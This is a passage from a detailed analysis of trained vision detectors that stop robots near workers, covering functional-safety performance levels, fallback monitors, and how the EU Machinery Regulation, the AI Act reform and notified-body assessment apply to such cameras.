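Both combinations located every joint of every person to within half a metre, which Bermuth and colleagues describe as 100% reliability over a short time. Even if all 1,100 images were independent, this result would only show with 95% confidence that the system misses a person in fewer than 0.27% of images, and the evidence is weaker because many were consecutive images from the same recording.

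The system has three detectors, but their results merge into one channel and a single computer checks the distance to the robot, so it isn't redundant under ISO 13849-1. Bermuth and colleagues therefore rate it category B, which can reach PL b at most. They suggest splitting the risks so that a separate PL d system covers faults in the robot and the detectors need only PL b.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the hardware instead. The team built two identical channels that can each stop the robot, using inexpensive processors that monitor each other. The longest delay from camera to stop signal in 10,000 cycles, or about six minutes of running, was 58 ms, but this is not a proven maximum.

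The researchers also introduced faults on purpose. The system detected a stalled processor in 2 ms and a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms. It took two seconds to detect a sensor fault because the designers had set a long delay to avoid false alarms. A worker could walk 3.2 m in that time, so the other channel would have to protect them. It would also have to work alone while the faulty channel restarts, which may take 40 seconds.

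Huang and colleagues present this as a practical path towards category 3 and PL d but don't claim certification. Their tests support the hardware part of that path. They included a scene with a partly hidden worker but report only how quickly the software ran, not how often it missed someone. Both channels use the same detection method, so if a box hides the worker from one, the other may well miss the worker too.

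Huang and colleagues' distance calculation also needs correcting. They used a large language model to help turn ISO 13849-1 into a formula, which ordinary code then applies while the robot runs. The formula multiplies the highest relative speed by the signal delay and adds 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the example cell, this gives 0.82 m. The formula from the robot standard gives 1.36 m even without the allowances for reach and position errors, mainly because it includes the distance the worker walks while the arm brakes. This error shows why engineers must verify the language model's output, as Huang and colleagues say.

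### A monitor that brings back the fixed zone

A maker could also use a conventional zone as a fallback. While the camera images resemble the training data, the detector lets the arm work close to people. When a monitor finds an unfamiliar image, the safety controller restores the fixed 2.31 m zone, which a laser scanner guards at PL d. The factory loses output only when this happens.

The fixed zone is off during close work, so the safety function then depends on the detector and the monitor together. If the detector misses 1 in 1,000 approaches, the monitor would have to catch all but about 1 in 30,000 of those misses to meet the PL d limit in the example cell. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses a monitor to find unfamiliar inputs to both pose estimation and movement prediction. But the detector may also miss a worker in an image that resembles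 its training data, and this kind of monitor has no basis for rejecting such an image. The monitor also has to respond quickly, because its reaction time adds to the separation distance during close work.

A stricter monitor catches more of the detector's misses but also makes the system return to the fixed zone more often. At 30 images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1 in 10,000 images does so about eleven times an hour. If a worker is close to the arm when that happens, the arm has to stop.

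Simple monitors are easier to prove than a trained detector. Software can check whether the image is bright enough and whether fixed marks on the floor are sharp and in the right place. A tester can switch off the lamp, smear the lens or turn the camera slightly and confirm that the arm stops each time. With these checks, the arm stops safely in several of the conditions that defeat two channels at once. The checks don't help when a worker is hidden behind a cardboard box, because the image is still bright and sharp, with every mark in its place.

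## When does the law require an independent body to assess the camera?

From 20 January 2027, a maker will need a notified body to sell the example camera in the EU with its trained detector deciding when the robot stops. Lawyers and engineers disagree about why. Some say the Machinery Regulation always requires a notified body for machine learning in a safety function. Others say this rule covers only systems that keep learning after sale, and that the maker of a fixed detector needs a notified body only because no harmonised standard covers the detector yet. The disagreement matters more for an integrator who develops a detector for its own cell, because under the second reading that integrator might need no outside assessment.

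### When a camera is a safety component

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies to safety components as well as to whole machines. A product is a safety component if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- Its maker sells it separately from the machine.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people.
- The machine could work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

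The example camera meets all four conditions. The arm could work without it, though not safely. If the camera also guided the arm to each part, the arm would need a camera to work. But an ordinary camera could provide that guidance, so the example camera would still be a safety component.

The definition includes software, so a company that sells only a trained detector, for customers to run with their own cameras, has the same duties as a company that sells a complete camera. If the CE marking can't go on the product, it goes on the packaging and the accompanying documents.

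A detector that an integrator develops for its own cell and never sells separately is legally part of the machine, not a safety component in this sense. Research prototypes may be exempt altogether, because the regulation doesn't apply to machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in a laboratory.

### The two lists in Annex I

For most machinery, the manufacturer checks its own product and signs the declaration without involving anybody else. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts.

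Part A has six entries, and the products they cover always need assessment by a notified body. Some entries cover conventional mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. Entry 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Entry 6 covers machinery with such a system built in, if the system has not been sold separately. In that case, the notified body has to assess only the system.

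The manufacturer of a Part A product can choose one of three procedures. In type-examination, a notified body certifies the product type, and the manufacturer then makes sure that production matches it. In full quality assurance, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system. In unit verification, it examines an individual product, which could suit an integrator who builds a single unusual cell.

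Part B has nineteen entries, including several kinds of saw and press. Entry 15 is "Protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". It doesn't distinguish between technologies, so it covers light curtains, laser scanners and cameras. A manufacturer of a Part B product can use any of the three procedures above, or can do its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards that are specific to that category and cover all the relevant safety requirements. Common specifications, which the Commission can write when suitable standards are blocked or late, would serve the same purpose. If the standards leave out any relevant requirement, the manufacturer has to go to a notified body.

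The regulation also has criteria for choosing between the lists. Every category in Annex I must present a serious inherent risk. It belongs in Part A if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- No harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant requirements.
- Similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the manufacturer's measures.
- Manufacturers repeatedly misapply the standards, and inspections haven't solved the problem.
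- The methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are uncertain.

The criteria about missing standards and uncertain methods both fit trained detectors well, whether or not the detectors keep learning. But these criteria are for the Commission to use when it amends the lists. A manufacturer has to use the entries themselves to decide which list its product is on.

### Does a fixed detector have "self-evolving behaviour"?

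The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Training changed the parameters of the example camera's detector many thousands of times, and they haven't changed since. Whether entry 5 covers the camera depends on whether the changes made during training count as self-evolving behaviour.

Pierrick Balaire, writing for the testing and certification company Intertek (2025), takes the broad reading, under which a fixed network does count. He argues that the regulation applies because of what a system can do, regardless of when it learned to do it. In his view, a fixed network's behaviour evolved during training and appears in operation. He includes pre-trained networks that classify or predict, combinations of several trained models, and systems that learned by trial and error before their makers froze them. One example he gives is a fixed network that looks for anomalies in manufacturing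 equipment. It responds to patterns nobody programmed it to recognise, so he considers it as unpredictable, for regulatory purposes, as a system that is still learning.

Balaire refers to "expert interpretations" without naming any, and doesn't discuss the passages of the regulation that are hardest to reconcile with his view. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, a summary by the same company, Intertek, is more cautious, saying only that fixed models "may" count. Intertek sells AI assurance services, so it would gain customers if the broad reading prevailed.

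The recitals of the European Union's regulation give the broad reading better support. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but don't create duties of their own. Recital 54 gives the reasons for putting self-evolving systems in Annex I: data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A fixed detector depends on its training data as much as a learning one does, and its parameters are just as hard to review. If those are the reasons for outside assessment, they apply to both kinds of detector.

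Supporters of the narrow reading rely on recital 55, which limits the rules on outside assessment of safety software to systems with self-evolving behaviour and excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), slides from an Austrian industry association, cites this recital to conclude that fully trained AI doesn't fall under the Part A entries. Osborne Clarke's *MVO und Product Compliance* (2026), slides from a law firm, also excludes systems that have finished their training.

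The recital is less clear than this suggests, because its exclusion has two conditions joined by "and". A fixed detector meets the condition about learning, because it can no longer learn. The other condition is about programming, and it is doubtful whether anyone "programmed" the detector to find people, since its developers never wrote down what a person looks like. Osborne Clarke lists the two conditions as separate exclusions, as if either were enough. If software must meet both, the exclusion may not cover a fixed detector.

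The wording of the entries is a stronger argument for the narrow reading. The entries require both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning. If training alone made behaviour self-evolving, every machine-learning model would qualify and the words "self-evolving" would add nothing. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats the two as separate properties. A supporter of the broad reading could reply that the phrase about machine learning only explains how the behaviour came about, and that laws often contain redundant wording.

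Other parts of the regulation also fit the narrow reading better, because they are about products that change after sale. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that may arise during the product's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. Control systems must not let a machine change its own settings dangerously, including during a learning phase. Recital 12 describes new machinery that can learn to perform new actions.

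A court would probably start from the wording, which fits the narrow reading better. But the broad reading fits the reasons behind the law better, and the word "partially" and the "and" in recital 55 would allow the court to adopt it.

Some cameras would be hard to classify even if everyone accepted the narrow reading. Suppose the detector is fixed, but the software keeps adjusting its safety margins to recent errors, as some of the conformal methods do. The camera's behaviour then changes in use without anyone reprogramming it, so it could well be partially self-evolving. If the maker instead retrains the detector in its own laboratory and sends customers a new version every six months, the camera is not changing by itself. The maker would still have to consider planned updates in its risk assessment, and the control system would have to keep a record of each safety software version for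 five years after its upload.

### The official guide has not settled the question

The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, and one group of its drafters is working on AI in safety functions. By April 2026 the group had made little progress towards agreement. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions", so the group's leader wrote a base proposal for the others to comment on. The group scheduled further meetings for June and July.

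The first four chapters came out in draft on 19 October, and the Commission's machinery experts approved them on 5 November. They cover protection against tampering and cyber attacks, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November, the editorial group hadn't yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The Commission still planned to publish the complete guide by the end of 2026.

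Even a clear answer in the guide wouldn't bind anyone. The European Commission's draft minutes from April, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), record its confirmation that the guide is purely supportive. In a separate discussion about seat belts, representatives of EU countries warned that courts would follow the legal text over any interpretation in the guide. A judgment from the EU's Court of Justice would settle the dispute. The Commission could also settle it by amending Annex I, but it would have to consult first, and the Parliament or the Council could block the change.

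### The example camera under both readings

Under the broad reading, the example camera is a Part A product and always needs a notified body.

The maker also needs a notified body under the narrow reading, which treats the camera as a device that detects people and places it in Part B. The maker could assess the camera without one only by following harmonised standards that cover everything relevant, including how well the detector finds people, and no such standard exists. IEC 61496-4-3, the specification for stereo cameras, excludes complex classification of objects, so it wouldn't be enough even if it were cited in the Official Journal. The Commission also told the April meeting that it would attach restrictions to older standards where they don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

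This makes the dispute less urgent for the camera maker. The three procedures involving a notified body are the same for both lists, so a type-examination certificate should satisfy either reading, provided the body's designation covers the product. If the maker relied on the narrow reading and assessed the camera itself, it would take a risk with no support from standards. An authority that disagreed could treat the missing notified body number as formal non-compliance, order the maker to correct it, and eventually restrict sales or recall the camera.

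Once a harmonised standard completely covers trained detectors, makers could go back to assessing their own cameras under the narrow reading. Under the broad reading, they would still need a notified body unless the Commission moved the category to Part B.

The two readings already give different results for a detector that an integrator builds into its own cell. Under the broad reading, entry 6 of Part A applies and a notified body has to assess the detector. Under the narrow reading, entry 6 doesn't apply, and Part B has no equivalent entry for built-in devices. Robot cells aren't in Annex I either, so the integrator could apparently assess the whole cell itself, even though no standard covers the detector and a company selling the same detector separately would need a notified body. It is hard to see why legislators would have wanted this result, which is a fair argument for the broad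 reading. Recital 54 does call for outside assessment whether or not a system is sold separately, but only for self-evolving systems.

The same applies to safety components outside Part B's categories. Balaire's anomaly detector doesn't detect people, so under the narrow reading its maker could assess it without an independent body, with or without a suitable standard, unless it counted as a logic unit, which has its own entry in Part B.

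| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Camera with a fixed detector, sold separately | Part B: notified body until harmonised standards cover everything relevant | Part A: always a notified body |
| Fixed detector that an integrator builds into its own cell | Apparently no notified body | Part A: always a notified body, for the detector only |
| Camera that goes on learning in use, sold separately | Part A: always a notified body | Part A: always a notified body |
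| 3D distance camera without machine learning, sold separately | Part B | Part B |
| Detector that only sounds a buzzer, with a light barrier protecting people | No notified body for the detector | No notified body for the detector |

An integrator who buys a camera that a notified body has already assessed doesn't have to repeat that assessment just because the camera is now part of a cell, but still has to assess the cell.

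If a conventional sensor protects people and the detector can only slow the arm, the detector doesn't ensure a safety function, so it doesn't matter under Annex I that it learns. The conventional sensor falls under Part B. Its maker may still need a notified body for a while, because the regulation has new requirements on protection against cyber attacks that older sensor standards don't cover. According to the Commission's minutes, the European standards bodies were aiming to publish a standard for these requirements in October 2026.

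Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. But according to the minutes, the maker needs a supplementary certificate for any new requirements that apply to the product, such as those on AI or cyber attacks. A camera maker therefore can't rely on an older certificate alone if the camera uses a trained detector.

The dispute may also affect the camera's design. The regulation has extra requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If a fixed detector also counted as self-evolving under these requirements, the camera in the example cell might have to record why it did or didn't stop the arm at each of a worker's 240 approaches per shift. A maker might want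 to keep such records anyway, because they would help investigate a missed detection.

### The AI Act's classification rule

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest product requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is such a product itself, and if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

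The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, explain these conditions. One of their examples of a safety component, almost identical to the example camera, is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or a lower speed to prevent injury.

Under the draft, makers can't necessarily avoid the classification by calling their product something else. A system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documents and advertising, so a maker who sells a camera as an assistance system but advertises it as preventing accidents could undermine its own case. A system can also be a safety component under the draft if its failure would endanger people, even if safety isn't its purpose. For example, a maker could describe a detector that cancels a laser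 scanner's stop whenever it recognises a vehicle as a way to increase output. The detector would still count as a safety component, because wrongly recognising a vehicle would prevent a protective stop.

In the draft, the Commission treats AI safety components in both parts of Annex I as high-risk, whichever assessment procedure the maker chooses. The condition about third-party assessment seems to exclude any Part B product whose maker follows harmonised standards and needs no notified body, but the Commission regards the compulsory use of those standards as equivalent scrutiny. This is a generous interpretation of "third-party", though the EU's 2025 law on toy safety uses the same logic. Makers of high-risk components still don't need a notified body where the Machinery Regulation allows self-assessment.

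The example camera is therefore high-risk under both readings of "self-evolving". The integrator's built-in detector is again the exception. If the narrow reading puts the cell outside Annex I, the cell needs no third-party assessment, and its detector wouldn't be subject to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems either.

The May text is a consultation draft that the Commission planned to revise after feedback. It also predates a reform that changed the definition of a safety component and the AI Act's treatment of machinery, so its passages on machinery need updating.

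### The July 2026 reform

The European Parliament and Council adopted the reform, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 8 July 2026, and it has been in force since 27 July. It moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, the Act still defines which systems are high-risk, but the requirements come through the law for that product.

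The text that legislators prepared for signature, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out how this will work for machinery. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by delegated acts, a type of law that the Commission writes itself and that the Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect those of the AI Act, which include the following:

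- Risk management, and checks on the quality of training and test data
- Technical documentation, automatic logs and clear instructions
- Human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- A quality management system at the company
- Monitoring after sale, and reports to authorities about serious incidents

The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two. To meet the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the acts by early June 2028, or by early April to allow for an extension. Camera makers will need the text much earlier, since they can't collect better training data for a detector they have already finished.

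Until the Machinery Regulation has AI standards of its own, a high-risk system that follows the harmonised standards written for the AI Act will be presumed to meet the regulation's AI requirements. It's less certain that following such a standard would let a Part B maker avoid a notified body, because self-assessment requires standards specific to the product category, and a general AI standard isn't specific to devices that detect people.

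Supporters of the reform want to stop two laws from regulating the same machine. The legislators give this overlap as their reason, and BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, an analysis from a British research institute, agrees that the reform resolves it. The example camera would mostly have faced two sets of requirements and documents. It would not necessarily have needed two examinations, because the AI Act already relied on the Machinery Regulation's assessment procedures. A single set of requirements should still be easier for a small camera maker to follow and for a notified body to apply consistently.

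The main argument against the reform is the delay. BISI describes it as a retreat from the EU's "regulation-first" approach. The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, so makers may be able to sell cameras with trained detectors for just over 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply. The original timetable would already have left a gap of about six months, because the AI Act's rules for products would have applied from 2 August 2027.

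The camera is still regulated during the gap. Its maker has to carry out a risk assessment, and the camera must either stay fully effective or give a stop command. A notified body can ask about training data, because it can hardly judge the detector without it. Until 2028, however, makers will lack a detailed list of AI requirements, including specific duties to monitor a detector after sale and report serious incidents. Those duties matter for trained detectors because some missed detections will be discovered only in use. The delay is more worrying for built-in detectors, which may have no notified body to ask about training data. Under the narrow reading, the new requirements might never apply to them.

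### Outside the EU

In the United States, no federal law requires an independent body to assess the camera's safety function before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, not camera makers. It has no standard specifically for robots and relies on its general rules for guarding machines and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. OSHA does require many kinds of electrical equipment in workplaces to be certified by a recognised laboratory, but this certification mainly covers electric shock and fire.

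ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of the 2025 robot standard, is voluntary, and so is certification like that which Sensory Robotics obtained from UL for its SR-1 system. An employer still has good reason to ask for both. After an accident, it would have to explain why it considered the cell safe, and compliance with a recognised standard is a much better explanation than the maker's assurance. But if a maker sold a camera with a trained detector and no certificate, the employer would have to judge the detector, usually with far less expertise than a notified body.

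Great Britain has kept its 2008 rules, which implemented the old EU directive. Their list of riskier products includes devices that detect people, and a maker who can't rely on suitable standards needs an independent "approved body" to assess them. This is close to Part B, but the list has no entry for self-evolving behaviour. The UK Government's *Machinery safety legislation call for evidence* describes the EU's compulsory outside assessments and its requirements for self-evolving machines, but says only that ministers are giving the reforms "due consideration".

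Northern Ireland follows EU rules for many goods, including machinery. According to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the Machinery Regulation applies there, but the only article of the July reform that applies is the one amending that regulation. A maker therefore has to deal with Part A, Part B and the dispute about fixed detectors when selling the example camera in Belfast, but not in Glasgow.

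## What can a notified body check today, and what is missing?

A notified body can assess the example camera today, because the law doesn't require a standard to exist first. It can check the electronics, the ordinary software, the response time and the maker's records of the detector's training. But notified bodies have no agreed way to judge training data or decide how much evidence is enough to show that missed detections are rare. Two bodies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same camera.

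### Three procedures

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), lets the maker choose among three procedures that involve a notified body.

| Procedure | What the notified body examines | Who checks production | What the maker must report later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-examination with production control | The design documents and a specimen | The maker alone | Changes that may affect the product's compliance |
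| Full quality assurance | The maker's quality system, and the documents for one model in each product category | The maker, with regular audits by the notified body | Planned changes to the quality system |
| Unit verification | One individual product | The notified body, unit by unit | Nothing specified |

Type-examination is the obvious choice for a camera produced in series. The maker applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it hasn't made the same application to another. The specimen must represent the planned production, and the certificate lasts at most five years. Software can easily confirm that the detector in each later camera has exactly the same parameters as the approved type, but lenses and image sensors vary more.

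A maker that retrains its detector often might prefer full quality assurance. If the approved quality system includes a method for testing each new version, the maker can apparently release new versions without asking the notified body every time. The body would then depend on that method to detect a version that has become worse at finding people. The body can make surprise visits and test products, but it doesn't have to test each version.

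In unit verification, the notified body decides which tests are appropriate where no harmonised standard exists. In type examination, if the maker hasn't followed harmonised standards, the body has to test whether the maker's own solutions meet the legal requirements.

### The file and the specimen

The maker's technical file contains the risk assessment, drawings, test reports and a list of the standards the maker followed. If the maker used something other than harmonised standards, it must describe how it met each legal requirement. For the example camera, the maker could cite IEC TS 62998-1 for the sensor and methods from ISO/PAS 8800 for the data.

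When sensor data control a safety-related operation, the maker must also describe in the file, where appropriate, the system's "general characteristics, capabilities and limitations", along with the data and the development, testing and validation processes. This is the closest the regulation comes to a rule on training data. A short summary might satisfy it, because the maker doesn't have to provide any images or a miss rate for each condition. A notified body that wants these has to ask for them, and it can refuse the certificate if the evidence doesn't convince it.

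The file also covers the source code or programming logic of the safety software, which national authorities can request if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand. The code that runs the detector fits this definition, but the parameters, which determine whom the detector finds, don't. An authority could argue that the parameters are part of the "programming logic", which the regulation doesn't define.

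The notified body can cut a cable, cover a lens or stall a processor on the specimen and measure how long the stop command takes. It can also have actors walk up to a robot. At one approach every ten seconds, 3,000 approaches would take a little over eight hours. If the camera missed nobody, the notified body could conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 1 in 1,000 approaches. The limit for the example cell is about 1 in 30 million, which is 30,000 times lower, so this result would not prove PL d.

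Such a test could still expose a bad detector, especially if the notified body chose the actors, clothing and boxes itself and kept them secret until the test, so that the maker couldn't train the detector on the same scenes.

Buyers may never learn which tests the notified body carried out, because it can release its evaluation report only with the maker's agreement, apart from what it must give the authorities. The certificate must list any conditions and any harmonised standards or other specifications the maker applied, so an integrator should ask for the certificate and its annexes.

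### What the law requires of the control system

The main requirements for learned behaviour are in the control systems section (1.2.1) of the regulation's Annex III. Several also apply to systems that don't use machine learning.

| Requirement | In the example camera | What a notified body can check |
|---|---|---|
| The system withstands expected stresses, outside influences and foreseeable attacks | Heat, welding flashes or a network intruder don't make the camera unsafe | Most of it, though only for the lighting and other conditions it tries |
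| Faults in hardware or logic don't lead to a hazardous situation | A failed processor stops the arm | Yes, by introducing faults |
| Errors in the control logic don't lead to a hazardous situation | A missed detection may count as such an error | The ordinary code, but only part of the detector's behaviour |
| The maker sets the limits of the safety function in its risk assessment | The maker lists the poses, clothing and lighting that the camera can handle | That the list is reasonable, but not that it is complete |
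| Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in a dangerous way, even while the machine is learning | The parameters stay locked | Yes, by trying to change them |
| The system logs interventions and new versions of safety software, and keeps the log for five years after each upload | Every retrained detector has its own version number | Yes |

A fixed detector easily meets the rule on changing settings. A camera that adjusts its own safety margins could also meet it if ordinary software let the camera enlarge the stopping zone but prevented it from shrinking the zone below a tested minimum.

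Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, also requires the maker to identify and protect software and data that are critical for compliance, which clearly include the detector's parameters. The product must be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of any change to it. An assessor can test all of this by loading altered parameters and checking whether the camera detects the change.

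The rule on errors in the control logic is much harder to apply. If a missed detection counts as an error in the logic, any miss that endangers a worker breaks the rule. Classifying the miss differently doesn't help the maker much, because section 1.4.3 requires protective devices to keep people from reaching parts while they are moving. Neither rule includes an acceptable failure rate. Standards translate these absolute requirements into performance levels and test pieces for laser scanners, but the notified body has to do this itself for a trained detector. PL d would be the natural performance level to borrow.

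A maker might point to another provision, under which a product that cannot meet every objective because of the state of the art must come as close as possible. This defence is weak in the example cell, where a laser scanner can already protect the worker. It might be stronger in a cell where no conventional sensor works.

If the extra requirements for self-evolving systems in section 1.2.1 apply to the camera, it must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must keep records of safety decisions for one year.

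These records could be useless for investigating missed detections. If the camera stores only its decisions, the record of a missed worker is identical to the record of an empty cell. Saving images only when the detector finds someone would leave out every complete miss. Saving every image, at 30 images a second and 100 kilobytes each, would take about 95 terabytes a year. A laser scanner could instead trigger the recording, so that the camera saved images only when something entered the zone. Under the regulation, the required records may be used only to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, so a maker would probably need a separate agreement with the factory to train on them.

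### The standards that committees have yet to write

The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the missing standards. The request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 20.1.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), usually called M/605, covers new and revised standards for the whole regulation. The standards should contain test methods, or equivalent approaches that others can verify and reproduce.

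The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) request new standards on machinery whose safety functions depend on self-evolving systems that use machine learning, and mention the same systems again under robotics. The deadline for the most urgent work was 20 January 2026, a year before the regulation applies. Follow-up work can continue until 2034.

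Three months after the request, the standards bodies' rapporteur for machinery told the Commission's experts that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He suggested that this might be because few machines seem to use AI-based safety systems, according to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). This explanation is plausible, but it also describes a deadlock. Makers have little reason to build such systems while nobody knows how to certify them, and with so few products, committees see little need to write standards.

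Even a willing committee couldn't settle what "self-evolving" means, because a standard under M/605 can't define legally relevant terms that the regulation leaves undefined. If the term excludes fixed detectors, the request's AI entries don't cover the example camera, and a standard for it would have to come under the more general entries on protective devices and emerging technologies.

The standard also couldn't make compliance depend on how a company organises itself or on its employees' qualifications. The existing methods for trained detectors are mostly steps for developers to follow, so the committee would need to turn them into technical requirements that an outsider can check. For example, requiring a company to have a procedure for reviewing labels probably wouldn't be acceptable, but requiring that no more than 1 in 1,000 people in the test images lack a label might be.

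The annexes to M/605 would improve the test data by calling for standards based on recent data that represent the EU's population, including people of different ages and heights. Where reasonable, the standards should also account for people who rely on aids. For a camera that recognises people, this could mean testing with workers who use wheelchairs or crutches, whose outlines may be rare in the training images.

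### Old standards with restrictions

The Commission and the standards bodies are working out which of the old directive's roughly 800 harmonised standards can be used under the new law. A committee compares each standard with the new requirements (a gap analysis), and outside consultants review the result. *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* (2025), from CECE, the European construction equipment association, reported that the Commission hoped to publish a first list in 2026.

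The review of about 670 standards was nearly complete by April 2026, according to the European Commission's minutes. A second batch of 60 to 80 was still to come, and publishing the first list was "a matter of priority". CECE's *Shaping the future of Machinery Regulation* (2025) reported that the Commission considered it legally possible to cite standards with restrictions. The Commission now plans to do this for standards that don't cover AI.

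If the Commission cited the robot standard again but excluded the requirements on AI, an integrator who followed it would still be presumed to comply on matters such as emergency stops and separation distances. Only the detector would need other evidence. This is a sensible way to avoid delaying hundreds of useful standards, but it leaves the detector, the hardest part of the example camera, without any support.

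To speed up the work, some participants in the April meeting suggested that the Commission adopt the stricter restriction whenever the committees and the consultants disagreed about a standard. CEN's *Harmonized standards in support of the Machinery Regulation* (2026) announced an online seminar on 14 September about the next steps in the gap analysis and a new annex for every standard. The annex must list all the legal requirements, which should make it easier for a maker to see that a standard leaves out AI.

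A court case had already caused delays. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which raised copyright problems. CEN and CENELEC stopped offering standards for citation, then resumed in October 2024 with purely European ones. Standards from ISO and IEC took longer, although the Commission cited the ISO robot standard under the old directive in September 2026.

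### What notified bodies have agreed among themselves

In 2025, the European Commission's experts also discussed what should happen if standards for Part B products, such as devices that detect people, came too late. An industry representative asked whether makers would then be exempt from outside assessment, and the Commission replied that this wasn't legally possible. So late standards mean more work for notified bodies on products for which they have the least guidance.

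The notified bodies' coordination group issues guidance called "recommendations for use", which helps different bodies treat the same question in the same way. One recommendation discussed at the 2025 meeting concerned a protective device that senses people. The European Trade Union Institute wanted it to name the relevant standards, because some devices work only if people wear special detectable clothing. A similar recommendation for trained detectors could set a minimum number of test subjects or list poses that every notified body has to test.

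At that time the group had a working group on AI-powered safety features. It was due to decide in June 2025 whether to set up a permanent group on the subject or assign it to an existing one. In April 2026 the experts endorsed sixteen recommendations, nine of them for the new regulation. The European Commission's minutes list the recommendations only by number, so they don't show whether any deal with AI.

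Without a shared method, the maker's choice of notified body can affect how strictly its camera is tested. One body might demand tests in which hundreds of people approach the robot, while another might accept the maker's own test results. A maker can't apply to both at once, but it can ask each what it requires and then choose the easier one. The European Union's regulation offers some protection against this, because a body must tell the others when it refuses a certificate, and the Commission and EU countries can obtain the results of its examinations.

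The maker also has to find a body with the right designation. Since January 2024, EU countries have been able to designate bodies under the regulation for particular procedures and product categories. A body needs staff with enough knowledge and experience of each kind of product it covers, which could be hard to show for trained detectors if few machines use them. Before applying, a maker should check the body's entry in NANDO, the Commission's public database. Machine-learning safety components are a separate category, and a designation for devices that detect people doesn't necessarily include it. The maker needs a body designated for that category if fixed detectors count as self-evolving.

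At the 2025 meeting, Ireland asked whether makers would need two notified bodies, one for machinery and one for AI. The Commission had no definite answer. The July 2026 reform has probably removed the problem, because the AI requirements will now come through the Machinery Regulation.

### Ways to proceed without a machinery standard

The reform also lets makers use the AI Act's harmonised standards until machinery has its own. These could give notified bodies a common set of questions about data quality, robustness and documentation. But a general AI standard is unlikely to specify how often a camera may miss a worker or which poses to test, so M/605 asks the machinery committees to write specific standards for their own products, taking the AI Act's standards into account.

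The supplementary certificates for products with older certificates can be limited to AI safety, according to the European Commission's April minutes. If a maker adds a trained detector to an already certified stereo camera, the notified body may not need to repeat the tests of the power supply and self-checks. But it can't examine the detector entirely separately from the camera, because a different lens or exposure time changes the images the detector receives.

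Testing companies are also trying to speed up assessment with simulation. In October 2026, the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press) reported on a project by the German testing company TÜV SÜD and the consultancy Accenture that uses technology from the chip maker NVIDIA (*德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证 生产设施投产时间有望提前30%*, 2026). They presented a concept called the Physical AI Safety Suite, which assesses a factory or warehouse in layers, from the layout through the robot fleet to the work of a single robot. It uses AI agents, simulation and digital twins (detailed computer models of real sites). TÜV SÜD expects the digital process to bring production sites into operation up to 30% sooner.

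A simulation of the example cell could quickly check thousands of walking routes against the stopping zone, or find places where the turntable hides a worker from the camera. Testing the detector itself is harder, because the notified body would need evidence that it responds to simulated workers as it does to real ones, including workers in unusual clothes or poses. The 30% figure refers to the start of production and doesn't measure how well the method finds missed detections.

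TÜV SÜD remains responsible for the independent assessment and certification. Keeping this work separate from design will need care, because the regulation bars a notified body from helping to design the products it assesses and from any consultancy that could compromise its judgement. If the same tool were used to suggest a camera position and later to approve it, an outsider could reasonably question the approval's independence.

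### Industry's request for more time

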